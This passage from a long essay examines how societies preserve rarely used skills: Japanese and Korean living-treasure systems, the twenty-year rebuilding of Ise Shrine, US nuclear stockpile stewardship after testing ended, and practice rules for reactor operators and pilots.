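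This ladder gives learners money and a recognised position long before old age, and it shows officials which arts have nobody in the lower ranks. But a student can hardly advance without the holder's approval. Guild masters had similar power over admission, and some used it to favour their sons. In Korea, an art may have only one holder. A student who thinks the holder is doing something wrong, or who learned a different version from someone in the next village, has good reason to keep quiet until the holder retires.

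In 1993 Korea asked UNESCO to adopt the idea worldwide, with a global list of masters modelled on the World Heritage List. Thirteen countries on UNESCO's board doubted that one system would suit every country. UNESCO settled for a programme called Living Human Treasures, which encouraged countries to set up their own systems and published guidelines for them. France began naming "masters of art" in 1994, and the Czech Republic, Senegal, Nigeria, Cambodia and Mongolia followed over the next sixteen years. UNESCO later dropped the programme in favour of its 2003 convention on intangible heritage, which lists practices rather than people.

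### Does recognition freeze an art?

Both countries modelled their protection of skills on their protection of buildings. Officials try to keep a protected temple as it was, and the same rule would require dancers to keep performing a protected dance as they did on the day it was designated. Aikawa-Faure, who used to run UNESCO's work on intangible heritage, considers this a serious fault and describes Japan's holder system as having become "immobilised or fossilised".

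The evidence is strongest for folk culture. Before the Japanese state began designating local customs in 1975, folklorists warned that official recognition would standardise them. Critics later found that performers of certain dances in Iwate, in the north, were preserving the outward form but losing what it had meant to them. In Korea, the researcher Keith Howard described how holders refined village traditions to please city audiences and the experts who reviewed them. Howard's example was a set of rice-farming songs from the island of Jindo, which had lost their connection to the place and work they belonged to.

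But machines now plant most of Korea's rice, so the songs would have lost the work they accompanied anyway. A polished stage version may be the only one that could have survived. Aikawa-Faure herself raises this possibility when she asks whether a distorted tradition is worse than none, and she accepts that designation has saved many practices in both countries.

Recent choices also suggest that Japanese officials have become less strict about change. 春夏冬 reports that the Council praised the Kyoto restaurateur for improving his stock by replacing dried bonito with dried tuna, and the master of flower arranging had introduced a new style in 1999. Korea went further in 2016 with a new law under which holders no longer had to keep the "original form" of a practice, only its essential character. Korea has also begun to designate customs that nearly everyone shares, such as making kimchi, without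 naming any holder.

Freezing a skill matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who repairs a seventeenth-century lacquer box should use the old method even if a better one exists. A musician who can only reproduce his teacher's performance has learned less than his teacher knew, since the teacher could presumably have played the piece differently.

Critics in both countries also complain that recognition harms the practices it leaves out, which they say are disappearing while journalists, officials and audiences pay attention to the designated ones. They may well be right, but the harm is difficult to prove. Villages were losing their young people anyway, and the practices that officials passed over may have been weaker to begin with. Showing that designation did the damage would require comparing undesignated practices with similar ones in places where nothing had been designated.

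### Whether the successors are as good

By 1993 Japan had recognised 199 individuals, and it has since added more, usually several a year. This is good evidence that these arts still produce people whom their colleagues regard as masters, but weaker evidence that the state's money was responsible, because many of the arts also have paying audiences and amateurs who take lessons. The pandemic showed how much they rely on both. Holders were still entitled to their grants throughout, but by the end of 2020 theatres had cancelled or postponed more than 4,800 performances of Kabuki, Noh, comic storytelling and similar arts, and people in traditional music and dance told the Council's committee that they could no longer keep up the everyday teaching on which succession depends.

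We also can't tell from the number of holders whether standards have slipped since 1955. The people best able to judge a Noh drummer are other Noh drummers, whose own standards may have slipped too. Old recordings and objects provide some check, because people can compare current work with them. The Agency monitors whether holders are still passing on their skills, but holders have little to fear from an inspection because nobody ever loses the title.

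Japan also has a title for craftspeople that is less prestigious than living national treasure but requires regular tests. The association that promotes traditional craft industries certifies "traditional craftsmen" who have at least twelve years' experience in their district. According to 伝統的工芸品産業振興協会's *令和８年度 事業計画書 収支予算書* (2026), candidates take practical, written and oral examinations, and those who pass must normally renew the title every five years by taking another test, for which they may submit a piece of their work. Renewal gives buyers some assurance that the holder has made something recently.

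## Ise Shrine: rebuilding on a fixed schedule

About every twenty years, carpenters at Ise in central Japan build a copy of the country's most revered shrine on an empty plot beside it. Priests carry the deity into the new building at night, and workers then take the old one apart. The first recorded rebuilding was in 690, and the 63rd is now under way. Japan's grants to named masters reward existing skill, while the priests at Ise give skilled people a large job with a fixed date.

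Ise Jingu is a complex of 125 shrines. The inner shrine is the home of the sun goddess Amaterasu, and the outer shrine is the home of a deity of food, clothing and shelter. The rebuilding probably covers only these two main shrines and fourteen affiliated ones, the number given in both MLIT's *Ise Jingu (long version)* (2018) and Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*. The Independent's *Why Japan's most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* instead reports that carpenters will replace all 125. *Shikinensengū* counts just over sixty structures, including treasure houses, fences and gates. Craftspeople also remake 1,576 objects for the deities, including clothing, weapons, weaving tools, horse harness and musical instruments.

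The buildings are made of plain cypress, with thatched roofs and posts set directly in the earth. Posts rot in damp ground, and thatch doesn't last long either.

### The present round

The opening rite took place on 2 May 2025, according to Newsday (2025), and the deity of the inner shrine should move in 2033, after 33 rites and ceremonies. The whole project will cost about $390 million.

Preparing the materials takes up much of the time. Wood Central's *Japan Kicks Off Sacred Ise Shrine Rebuild Using 13,000 Cypress Trees* (2026) reports that the logs spend two years in a pond, which draws out oils, then a year outdoors and a year being finished before the carpenters start work on them. The reeds for the thatch take about eight years to grow to the right length.

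The largest trees are two or three hundred years old, so today's builders depend on foresters who worked for feudal lords. The shrine began a 200-year planting plan of its own in 1923, and by 2013 its forest could supply a quarter of the timber.

The number of carpenters is harder to establish. The Encyclopedia of Shinto gives 122,000, which must mean days of work. At 250 working days a year, that would keep about 60 carpenters busy for eight years, or about 120 for four. In an Associated Press report carried by The Independent, the art historian Yukio Lippit said that ten carpenters' studios are permanently resident at Ise and that others join them for the rebuilding. Nikkenren (2013), the Japanese builders' federation, noted after a visit that the shrine also runs its own woodworking yard.

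Far more people help haul the logs. *第１次「陸曳」５万7900人参加 最終日も威勢良く* (2026), a report in the local newspaper 伊勢新聞, counts 57,900 people who pulled timber through the streets on fifteen days in May and June 2026, about 20,000 of them from other parts of Japan. A second hauling will follow in 2027. Pulling a rope takes no rare skill, but it gives many people a personal reason to want the next rebuilding to happen.

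### Who has paid

In the symposium *伊勢の式年遷宮を考える*, the historian Noboru Okada (2013) traced how the rebuilding was funded. At first, households that owed their taxes to the shrine paid for it, and provincial storehouses made up any shortfall. From 1076 the court imposed a rice levy on estates throughout the country, but landowners kept asking for exemptions, and two successive military governments struggled to make them pay. The levy ended in 1431. Regular rebuilding stopped after 1434 at the outer shrine and after 1462 at the inner shrine. The shrine's own estates could not replace the levy, since their number fell from 181 in 1452 to 68 in 1526.

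The warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi paid for the revival. In 1582 a priest asked Nobunaga for a thousand strings of coins. Nobunaga gave three thousand, which Ise's city library values at 300 to 450 million yen today, and told his officials to supply more from a castle storehouse when the shrine needed it. He died that June. Hideyoshi, his successor, added gold and rice, and the rebuilding of both shrines went ahead in 1585. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, then paid the full cost until the modern state took over in 1869.

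State funding ended in 1945, when Japan lost the war and the shrine became a private religious corporation. It has since relied on its own income and donations. The next rebuilding was due in 1949 but took place in 1953 because the emperor wished to postpone it. About seven million people now visit each year, or 140 million over twenty years, so the current rebuilding costs less than three dollars a visit. With so many visitors, the shrine can probably afford this, but few endangered crafts could attract a small fraction of that number.

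### How a date keeps people in practice

Ise replaces its shrine buildings on a fixed schedule rather than when they fail, as most owners would, so much of the old wood is still good. Builders have used some of it for the great gate in front of the bridge to the inner shrine, and other shrines around Japan take some of the rest.

The shrine's patrons have even refused to let the buildings last longer. According to Okada, two men warned Emperor Meiji in 1906 that the supply of large trees would run out. They proposed standing the posts on stones and covering the ground below with concrete, so that a building would last fifty or sixty years while new trees grew. The emperor wanted to keep the ancient way of building, so he had some 8,000 hectares of forest reserved for the shrine instead. An ordinary client might well have accepted the proposal. Under it, the carpenters would have had about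 a third of the work, and most would have taken part only once.

With a twenty-year interval, someone who joins one rebuilding as a learner at 25 can lead the next at 45 and may still be able to advise at 65. The great shrine at Izumo has a similar rite about every sixty years, which is too long an interval for anyone to fill all three roles.

Takami Kawai, a carpenter who worked on the 62nd rebuilding, told Kyoto Journal how he got the job. He was thatching roofs when he happened to mention the rebuilding during a break, and a colleague was already working on the preparations. A few days later somebody asked Kawai for a CV, and he was later invited to an interview. He passed the tests and worked at the shrine for three and a half years. He had missed the first half-year, when the carpenters rebuilt the bridge, and was determined to work on the next rebuilding from start to finish.

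His story fits the idea of learning in one round and returning in another, but he did not come from a line of Ise carpenters. He learned much of his trade on old thatched houses, and between rounds he ran a traditional construction company. Nobody could stay good at joinery by practising it for only a few years in every twenty. Ise therefore depends on a wider market for traditional carpentry, to which it adds a large order every twenty years. Its rebuilding schedule preserves the knowledge specific to its own buildings.

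Kawai's idea of good work suits a place where craftsmen make copies. He said that a craftsman does exactly what the brief requires, and that adding an artistic touch is as much a failure as leaving something out. But he also said that the clients are gods, who don't always make the brief clear, so the craftsmen often have to decide for themselves.

The builders can at least look at the previous version, since the old and new buildings stand side by side for a few months before workers dismantle the old one. According to Ise's city library, the rite for raising the ridge beam also begins with a survey of whether the main hall stands where the old rules place it. Both checks would catch a large mistake, but a tiny change in the same direction each time could still get through. If every rebuilding made a post half a centimetre thicker, nobody would notice, but after sixty rebuildings it would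 be 30 centimetres thicker.

### Why twenty years

There is no good evidence that anyone chose the twenty-year interval in order to train carpenters. Wong visited the shrine's museum and reports in *Evolving to stay the same Shikinen Sengu, Ise Jingu's Largest Ritual* that "no one knows for sure" why the rebuilding takes place. The Encyclopedia of Shinto quotes tenth-century regulations that require new materials every twenty years, but the quoted passage doesn't explain the number.

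Passing on technique is one of several theories about the length of the rebuilding interval. Others connect it with how long stored rice keeps, or with the stages of human life. Mie University's *神宮再発見* (2013) mentions the calendar Japan had adopted from China, which added seven months every nineteen years to keep the lunar months in step with the seasons.

The early arrangements count somewhat against the training theory. Okada explains that the court used to send a master carpenter and forty others from the capital, because local people could not have built the shrines without them. The court's carpenters knew how to build palaces, so they presumably had plenty of practice elsewhere. A local body of about 44 carpenters took over only in the Middle Ages. The schedule may have become a means of training long after it became a religious duty.

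Shrines could also abandon a schedule. Three other important shrines, Sumiyoshi, Katori and Kashima, used to rebuild everything every twenty years. In 812 officials told the court that the custom was doing considerable harm, and got permission to rebuild only the main halls and repair the rest as needed. Lippit says many shrines have given up regular rebuilding altogether. Ise is famous because it is the exception, and it had the imperial family's support.

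### The missing century

The inner shrine missed about six regular rebuildings between 1462 and 1585. The gap lasted 123 years, so no carpenter could have worked on both the rebuilding before it and the one after. Journalists still often describe the rebuilding as unbroken. Wood Central, for example, wrote in April 2026 that Japan had completed it "without interruption" for more than thirteen centuries.

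In *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi*, the architectural historian Inoue argues that the shrines fell into ruin during this time, and that the priests and carpenters who rebuilt them had "no exact memory" of how they had looked. Their work was therefore imprecise, and today's shrines differ from the originals. Inoue adds that the buildings changed again after 1868, when a revival of Shinto led master carpenters to refine them with parts of outstanding quality. He compares the modern shrine to a large piece of craftwork.

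There is little evidence of the shrine's original form. Archaeologists have found postholes from prehistoric buildings, and some prehistoric pictures show houses with raised floors and tall posts holding up the ridge of the roof. Ise has both features, so the general type is ancient. But postholes give little idea of a building's walls or roof.

Inoue also points to features that look Buddhist. The buildings at Ise are arranged symmetrically, and the main ones have front steps and wooden-floored corridors around them, as in the style of temple that reached Japan from the continent in the sixth century. These features make Ise a poor guide to prehistoric building. They are weaker evidence of what happened in 1585, because Buddhism arrived more than a century before the first recorded rebuilding, and the shrine may have had some of these features from the start.

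Modern reconstructions of prehistoric buildings can't settle the matter, because archaeologists with only post holes to go on have tended to copy the rest from Ise. That is why the reconstructions look so much like the shrine. Inoue would prefer archaeologists to look at houses in Sulawesi, Indonesia, where people still build with raised floors and ridge posts. He thinks these houses share a distant Chinese ancestor with Japan's.

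Inoue may make the builders of 1585 sound more ignorant than they were. Hereditary priests still served the shrines, and Okada describes a compilation of records from fifteen regular and temporary rebuildings between 1038 and 1304. Builders with such records would not have had to guess at everything. But such records omit much that a carpenter needs, and nobody living had worked on the previous building or could compare the new one with a sound old one. Inoue cannot show exactly what went wrong in 1585, and for the same reason nobody can show that the copy was right. Later rebuildings have kept carpenters in practice at making the revived version, but this practice is not evidence of what the earlier version was like.

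Nishina Shinmei Shrine, a smaller shrine in the mountains of Nagano, has the oldest surviving buildings in the same style as Ise's. *Japan's Oldest Extant Shrine in the Shinmei-zukuri Style* (Government of Japan, 2020) quotes a representative of the shrine's parishioners, who says that it has held its own twenty-year rite without a break, even in wartime. Wooden plaques record the rites back to 1376. Since the seventeenth century, however, builders have only repaired the main hall and renewed its roof, instead of rebuilding it as Ise does. The hall is now nearly four hundred years old and anyone can examine it, but Nishina's carpenters no longer get to build one, as Ise's do every twenty years. Ise's own main hall dates from 2013, and Nishina's is still too recent to show what Ise looked like in 1462.

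Ise had another break in 1871, although this time the rebuilding went on as usual. The new government was going to pay the priests' salaries and wanted fewer of them, so it dismissed nearly all the hereditary priests and appointed its own. A few years later, at his study meetings on the ancient chronicles, Prince Asahiko, the shrine's chief ritual officer, asked the new priests how things were done at Ise and what they meant. They replied that they had been appointed in May 1871 and knew nothing about earlier times. In 1882 the prince founded a school at Ise to recover the shrine's old traditions. It later became Kogakkan University, where Okada taught.

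## US nuclear weapons laboratories: keeping judgement alive after testing ended

On 23 September 1992, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico set off a nuclear explosion under the Nevada desert. It was the 1,054th American test and the last before a moratorium, according to *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021). Ise's carpenters can see whether their building stands up, but the people responsible for American nuclear weapons have not exploded one since 1992. They must still tell the president every year whether the weapons would work.

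Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs. Lawrence Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 and also designs the nuclear parts of weapons. A third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for the other parts, which it can still test. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate refused to ratify it in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security*. The moratorium on testing continued even without ratification.

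The federal government is these laboratories' only customer, and it has kept funding them generously. But since testing ended, their experts no longer find out through their work when their judgements are wrong.

### How designers learned before 1992

Weapons designers used to predict what a device would do and then test whether they were right. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), George Miller, a former director of Livermore, recalls joining a design team there in 1974 whose design did not perform as expected. The laboratory put him in charge, and in about four months his team designed, built and successfully tested a completely new one. Tests later became slower to prepare. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an anthropologist's study of Los Alamos, reports that by the end of the Cold War a single test could take from six months to five years.

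For a 1995 article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers about what they learned from this cycle. The designers relied on large computer programs, called codes, but said even the best codes left out important physics. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Knowing when to trust a code took judgement, and one designer who tried to put that judgement into a classified textbook gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

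A newcomer with a good physics degree needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. Some of their work was routine. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a component, it asked the laboratory whether the damage mattered, and Livermore's designers answered 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

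Tests were also a way to judge the designers. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who spent years studying Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how their proposals were received. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert pointed out that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons design never had anything similar because everyone understood that tests served that purpose.

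Many of the people who gave these accounts were fighting a test ban at the time, so they had a reason to exaggerate, as MacKenzie and Spinardi noticed. But the few designers who favoured a ban agreed that the work depended on tacit knowledge, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to emphasise what their codes could do.

Nuclear tests gave only indirect evidence about most of the weapons in storage, but plenty of evidence about whether the designers knew what they were doing. Miller says that there were never enough tests to certify a weapon from the results alone, and that weapons were almost never tested in anything like the conditions of their intended use. Gusterson, quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Tests Have Changed, but They Never Really Stopped*, adds that very few tests checked whether an existing weapon still worked. Almost all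 of them were tests of new designs.

### Three generations of designers

In *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, a 2005 chapter, Gusterson compared three generations of weapons scientists. The first, in the 1940s and 1950s, worked the subject out without teachers and tested new ideas often and quickly. The second learned from the first as apprentices. By then the basic problems had been solved, tests cost more, and a designer could spend years on a small improvement. The third arrived as testing ended. They learn from simulations, old test records and older colleagues, and put more and more effort into refining what their predecessors already knew.

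In a later essay, the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson writes that Livermore kept training people through new forms of apprenticeship and found new ways of deciding whose judgement counts. But he recalls a senior designer telling him in 1995 that novices relying on computer code were like drunk drivers who feel sure they are driving well.

The scientists' work also changed from designing weapons to assessing whether defects in old ones were serious enough to matter. One Los Alamos scientist told McNamara, "We're not designers anymore and some people around here don't like that idea." A designer in 1974 had to make something work, but an assessor may spend an entire career without anyone finding out whether his assessments were right.

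### What the government bought in place of tests

The laboratory directors had argued hard against a test ban. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited them to Washington for two days to explain why they needed more tests. To their dismay, she also invited three physicists who disagreed. One was Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and for years the laboratory's only public dissenter on testing. Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended. Their accounts differ, but all say the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director volunteered that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received the same resources as before.

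The result was the Stockpile Stewardship Program. According to Gusterson, it cost $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion a year by 2015. The money paid for some of the world's fastest supercomputers, an X-ray machine at Los Alamos for studying the non-nuclear stage of a weapon's operation, and the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, the most powerful laser in the world. The laboratories also continued to run "subcritical" experiments at the Nevada site, which use nuclear material but stop short of a nuclear explosion.

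*The Artisanal Nuke*, a thesis from the US Air Force's university, calls all this "very much an artisanal preservation effort". That seems to describe subcritical experiments well. Hundreds of scientists, engineers and technicians prepare each one, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and miners, electricians and pipefitters maintain the tunnels. A named physicist designs each experiment, and a different person can take that role for the next, so more than one person gets the practice. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) explains in its magazine that these experiments tie the computer models to real data, and that scientists can be more confident the closer an experiment comes to real conditions.

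The laser has given the laboratories a failed public prediction, which they otherwise lack. It was meant to make a tiny capsule of fuel "ignite", or release more energy than the laser put in. A former director of the facility predicted that this would happen by late 2012. It did not, and according to a government report that year, the shots were producing less energy than the codes had predicted. The scientists succeeded in December 2022. Miller takes the success as evidence that the stewardship approach can solve very hard problems, and says that working on the laser teaches young scientists to question their assumptions. Both points are reasonable, but the episode also shows that capable people with excellent codes could be badly wrong about a related problem, and that they found out only because they could run the experiment.

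### Why there are two laboratories

Each year the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, separately assess the stockpile. Their assessments go to the president through the secretaries of energy and defence. They must include an opinion on whether the country needs a nuclear test. Miller describes how a director prepares his:

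1. The team responsible for a weapon presents its evaluation.
2. A "red team" inside the laboratory, whose job is to find fault, reviews the weapon independently.
3. A team from the rival laboratory does the same.

The commander has a separate panel of experts.

Los Alamos and Livermore have been rivals from the start. When Livermore's first test failed in 1953 and left its tower standing, the staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but Los Alamos photographers took pictures of it first. A rival laboratory has no wish to spare anyone's feelings, unlike a guild inspector, who had to go on living among the weavers whose cloth he rejected.

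Rivalry would be of limited use if both laboratories worked the same way, because a mistake in a code gives everyone who runs it the same wrong answer. If the reviewers write their own code and do their own calculations, the two answers will probably differ, and somebody has to find out why. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) therefore recommended that both laboratories keep independent design capabilities "using different approaches and methods". The study, by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also warned that reviewers drawn only from inside a programme may be too close to it to notice subtle weaknesses.

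A made-up example shows how much the independence matters. Suppose a weapon could develop any of a hundred flaws, and each laboratory would miss ten of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, a flaw has a one in ten chance of escaping each laboratory, so about one of the hundred will escape both. But if five of each laboratory's ten misses come from the same misleading record of an old test, both will miss those five, however hard they compete.

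This is a limitation, because there is only one archive of American tests, and Miller acknowledges that the assessors all work from the same data. The same agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, also owns and funds the laboratories. A review by Livermore is therefore independent of the staff and codes at Los Alamos, but not of the NNSA. Miller wants Congress to require a wide-ranging external review with access to the secret data, which would be the first since 1999.

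The National Academies committee thought the reviews were working well. Its members suggested that the greatest benefit may come before the reviewers arrive, since designers who have to recalculate everything for a critical audience often find their own mistakes. They also looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear example. This is only mildly reassuring, because the committee could not have known about a flaw that both laboratories had overlooked and that only a nuclear test could expose.

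### Skills that went unused

The committee was much more worried about design. During the Cold War, teams from Los Alamos and Livermore regularly competed to design a new weapon, and some competitions produced a prototype. By 2015 there had been no full competition since the moratorium began. Most refurbishments largely rebuilt the original nuclear parts, so they didn't exercise the same skills.

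In the 2000s the laboratories competed on paper in a design study for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The National Academies credited the study with producing original designs and motivating staff. But the experts at each laboratory had no chance to criticise the other's ideas, or to answer criticism of their own, before NNSA and the military saw the final versions. The study left deep resentment, and the laboratories never built the winning design, so nobody learned whether it was practical. The National Academies committee recommended regular competitions in which teams would build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion, knowing it would never enter service.

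Late in 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. The law requires NNSA to keep exercising all the skills needed to conceive, design, build and certify a nuclear weapon, to pass them from one generation of designers to the next, and to demonstrate them from time to time, for instance by making prototypes. It is one of the few cases of a legislature ordering people to practise a skill so that they won't lose it. A prototype can show that a design is buildable, but without a nuclear test its designers never learn whether it would have exploded as they predicted.

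Skills disappeared from the factories as well. In the 2000s NNSA was refurbishing a Navy warhead, the W76, and needed more of a secret material called Fogbank, but the plant that made it had closed. The congressional auditors, GAO, reported in 2009 that NNSA had finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year later than planned, and had spent $69 million on the problems with Fogbank. GAO explained that NNSA had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Engineers thought they had a method in March 2007, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, but the material had problems in the final tests and took more than another year to get right.

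In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank but conceded that retirements had made the work harder. The Washington Examiner, however, says that NNSA used the phrase "lost knowledge". The Center, which favours fewer nuclear weapons, blamed bad management, because NNSA had planned for this risk and then failed to carry out the plan. Lost knowledge and bad management were probably both to blame. Good managers would have started earlier, and they would have needed to because the people who knew how to make Fogbank had gone.

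Relearning the skill after about two decades delayed the work by one year and cost $69 million, which is modest. The engineers could do it because they could test each batch and see when one had failed. NNSA has since had to restore at least one other process. In November it announced, in *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026), that the country could make a specialised material for its weapons for the first time in twenty years.

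Fogbank is a problem for one of the main alternatives to stewardship. Kidder, later joined by the physicist Richard Garwin, thought that the United States should replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested ones, as Ise does with its shrine. The country would then depend less on the judgement of people who had never seen a test. But it would still need people who could make the copies and judge whether they were close enough to the originals. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that no two batches of a material are quite the same, that suppliers go out of business, and that the documents never specify everything.

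### Can anyone prove the experts wrong?

The directors have officially reported every year that they see no technical need for a test, and designers at Livermore told Gusterson that their experiments, their codes and their colleagues' opinions all agreed. Miller goes further, arguing that the laboratories understand the weapons better than they did when they could test them. For example, from the 1960s, when scientists compared their codes with test results, the explosions appeared to violate conservation of energy. While testing continued, designers could adjust their codes to match the results and carry on. After testing ended in 1992, they needed to know what was really happening, and they eventually solved the puzzle. This shows that frequent feedback can allow people to be right without understanding why.

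Two physicists from Los Alamos, John Hopkins and David Sharp, made the opposite case in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019). They did not dispute that the science had advanced, but argued that the old tests were of newly made weapons, whereas those in storage have aged and been refurbished. Small changes can have large effects, so an old result may not still apply. Scientists check a simulation against the archive, but that shows only that it fits results they already had. They have reason to trust a simulation when it has correctly predicted results that nobody knew yet, and they can't establish that without new tests.

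Hopkins and Sharp believe that, as a result, the standard has quietly fallen from direct evidence that a weapon works to "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance". The government can still order a test if the assessors find a serious problem, but some serious problems in the past were discovered only through testing. They write that today's designers are bright and careful, but that Cold War designers were too and were still often surprised.

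Miller replies that assessors can measure many effects of ageing directly, and that they compare the uncertainty about each one with the margin by which the weapon should work. He also points out, correctly, that certification always depended on expert judgement. But this doesn't fully answer Hopkins and Sharp, who are right that the experts used to be corrected regularly and no longer are. Losing that correction doesn't necessarily make the weapons unreliable, and neither side can show from public evidence whether they are.

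It is also hard to take either side's confidence at face value. The laboratories insisted that tests were essential when tests were their main business. Gusterson observes that within about ten years Livermore's staff had reached a consensus that tests were not essential. In 1992 Miller told Congress that further limits on testing would be imprudent until someone found a way to prevent "the erosion of nuclear weapon expertise and judgement", but he changed his mind in the same period. He may well have been persuaded by the evidence, but he also helped to create the programme he now defends. Even so, he names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories.

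### The argument over testing again

The question became urgent in the autumn of 2025. In September Mark Schneider, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, called for new tests, partly because he thought the laboratories had acquired a vested interest in stewardship. In October a nominee for a senior post at NNSA said that the annual assessment already determines whether there is a technical reason to test (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). At the end of that month President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some people thought the president meant explosions and others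 thought he meant missiles, and later statements by his officials did not settle it.

The specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought testing would backfire. If the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, and they would learn more because they have tested far less. Miller objects to the cost as well. The country spent $548 million on testing in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, and he expects a new programme to cost substantially more. NNSA's budget for research, testing and engineering is $3.28 billion, so tests on the old scale would take at least half of it unless Congress found new money.

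Miller's most interesting argument is that a few tests would do little for the designers' judgement, because the tests would probably succeed, and success could make an overconfident designer more so. Suppose a sound designer's devices work 95 per cent of the time and an overconfident designer's work 80 per cent of the time, and we don't know which designer we are watching. One success raises the probability that this is the sound designer from 50 per cent to only 54. If the task is so difficult that the sound designer succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the overconfident one 30 per cent, one success raises it to 70. Miller accepts that a large programme of difficult tests, with failures allowed, would deal with overconfidence, but he doesn't think it is necessary or worth the money.

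Scheber (2025), writing for the same institute as Schneider, asks for more experimental work so that inexperienced designers can "push the limits of design, explore concepts, and develop judgment skills". Subcritical experiments and prototypes could supply much of that without breaking the moratorium, provided the designers commit to a prediction beforehand and the laboratory lets them try things that may fail.

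In 2026 the argument was partly about what other countries were doing. On 30 September NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) connects the experiment with allegations that China is testing in secret. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the US and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites.

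Meanwhile, the people who remember testing are leaving. In 2015 the National Academies expected the number of scientists and engineers at Los Alamos and Livermore with hands-on experience of weapons design and nuclear tests to "reach zero in the next decade or so". The laboratories don't appear to publish a current count, but it must be small. Someone who was 25 at the last test is now 59, and anyone who had by then finished the ten years of training that designers described to MacKenzie and Spinardi is probably close to 70. The laboratories have plenty of recruits. According to Ambrose, their directors told a conference in Washington that they had added thousands of staff in recent years and were now concentrating on keeping them. If the United States tested again, nearly all the designers predicting the result would be doing so for the first time.

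## Pilots, reactor operators and navigators: practice required by rule

Airline pilots and reactor operators have steady employers, but machines do most of the routine work, so a pilot may go months without navigating unaided and an operator may never face a serious accident. Airlines and power companies have little commercial reason to pay for skills they hardly ever use. Regulators have therefore set practice minimums, which require a person to perform a skill a certain number of times in a given period to stay qualified. Employers have to pay for this practice because they may not use anyone who has fallen short. The US Navy, by contrast, stopped teaching navigation by the stars for about ten years, then decided it wanted the skill back.

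### Seven shifts a quarter

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who handle a reactor's controls. *Operators' Licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, which is about a tenth of a full-time job. The operator must fill a post that requires a licence during those shifts, so observing doesn't count. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under a qualified colleague before returning, and those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

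The shift rule requires operators to have done the job recently, but a shift counts even if nothing goes wrong. The NRC therefore also requires a written examination, a yearly operating test and rehearsals of particular events. Every year operators practise starting up and shutting down the reactor, and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years they practise for rarer problems, such as a broken main steam pipe or a fault in an automatic system that affects the reactor's power.

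Operators can't safely practice for a broken steam pipe on a real plant, so they rehearse such events on a simulator that copies their own plant's control room. The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator against the plant and correct any differences. But the owner can check the simulation of an accident the plant has never had only against a prediction, much as the weapons laboratories must now do with their codes.

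The owner does not have to follow the list of events if the NRC approves a programme that the owner has built from a systematic analysis of the job and revises according to how trained operators perform at work. This lets the owner concentrate on what its operators do badly, but an outsider can no longer tell from the regulations what they have practised. The yearly test is compulsory either way. The owner normally gives the test, even though it needs its operators to pass. As a safeguard, the NRC can ask to see the tests or give its own.

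### Three takeoffs and landings

The equivalent rule for airline pilots, *Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires at least three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are to fly. Pilots may do these in a simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more takeoffs and landings observed by a check pilot, who can require extra manoeuvres. One of these takeoffs must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the worst conditions in which the airline is allowed to land.

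Relief pilots on long flights take over while others rest, so they get few landings. They routinely renew their takeoff and landing qualification in a simulator, according to FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* Many domestic pilots also had to do this during the pandemic. A pilot could meet the minimum with about a dozen takeoffs and landings a year, all in a simulator.

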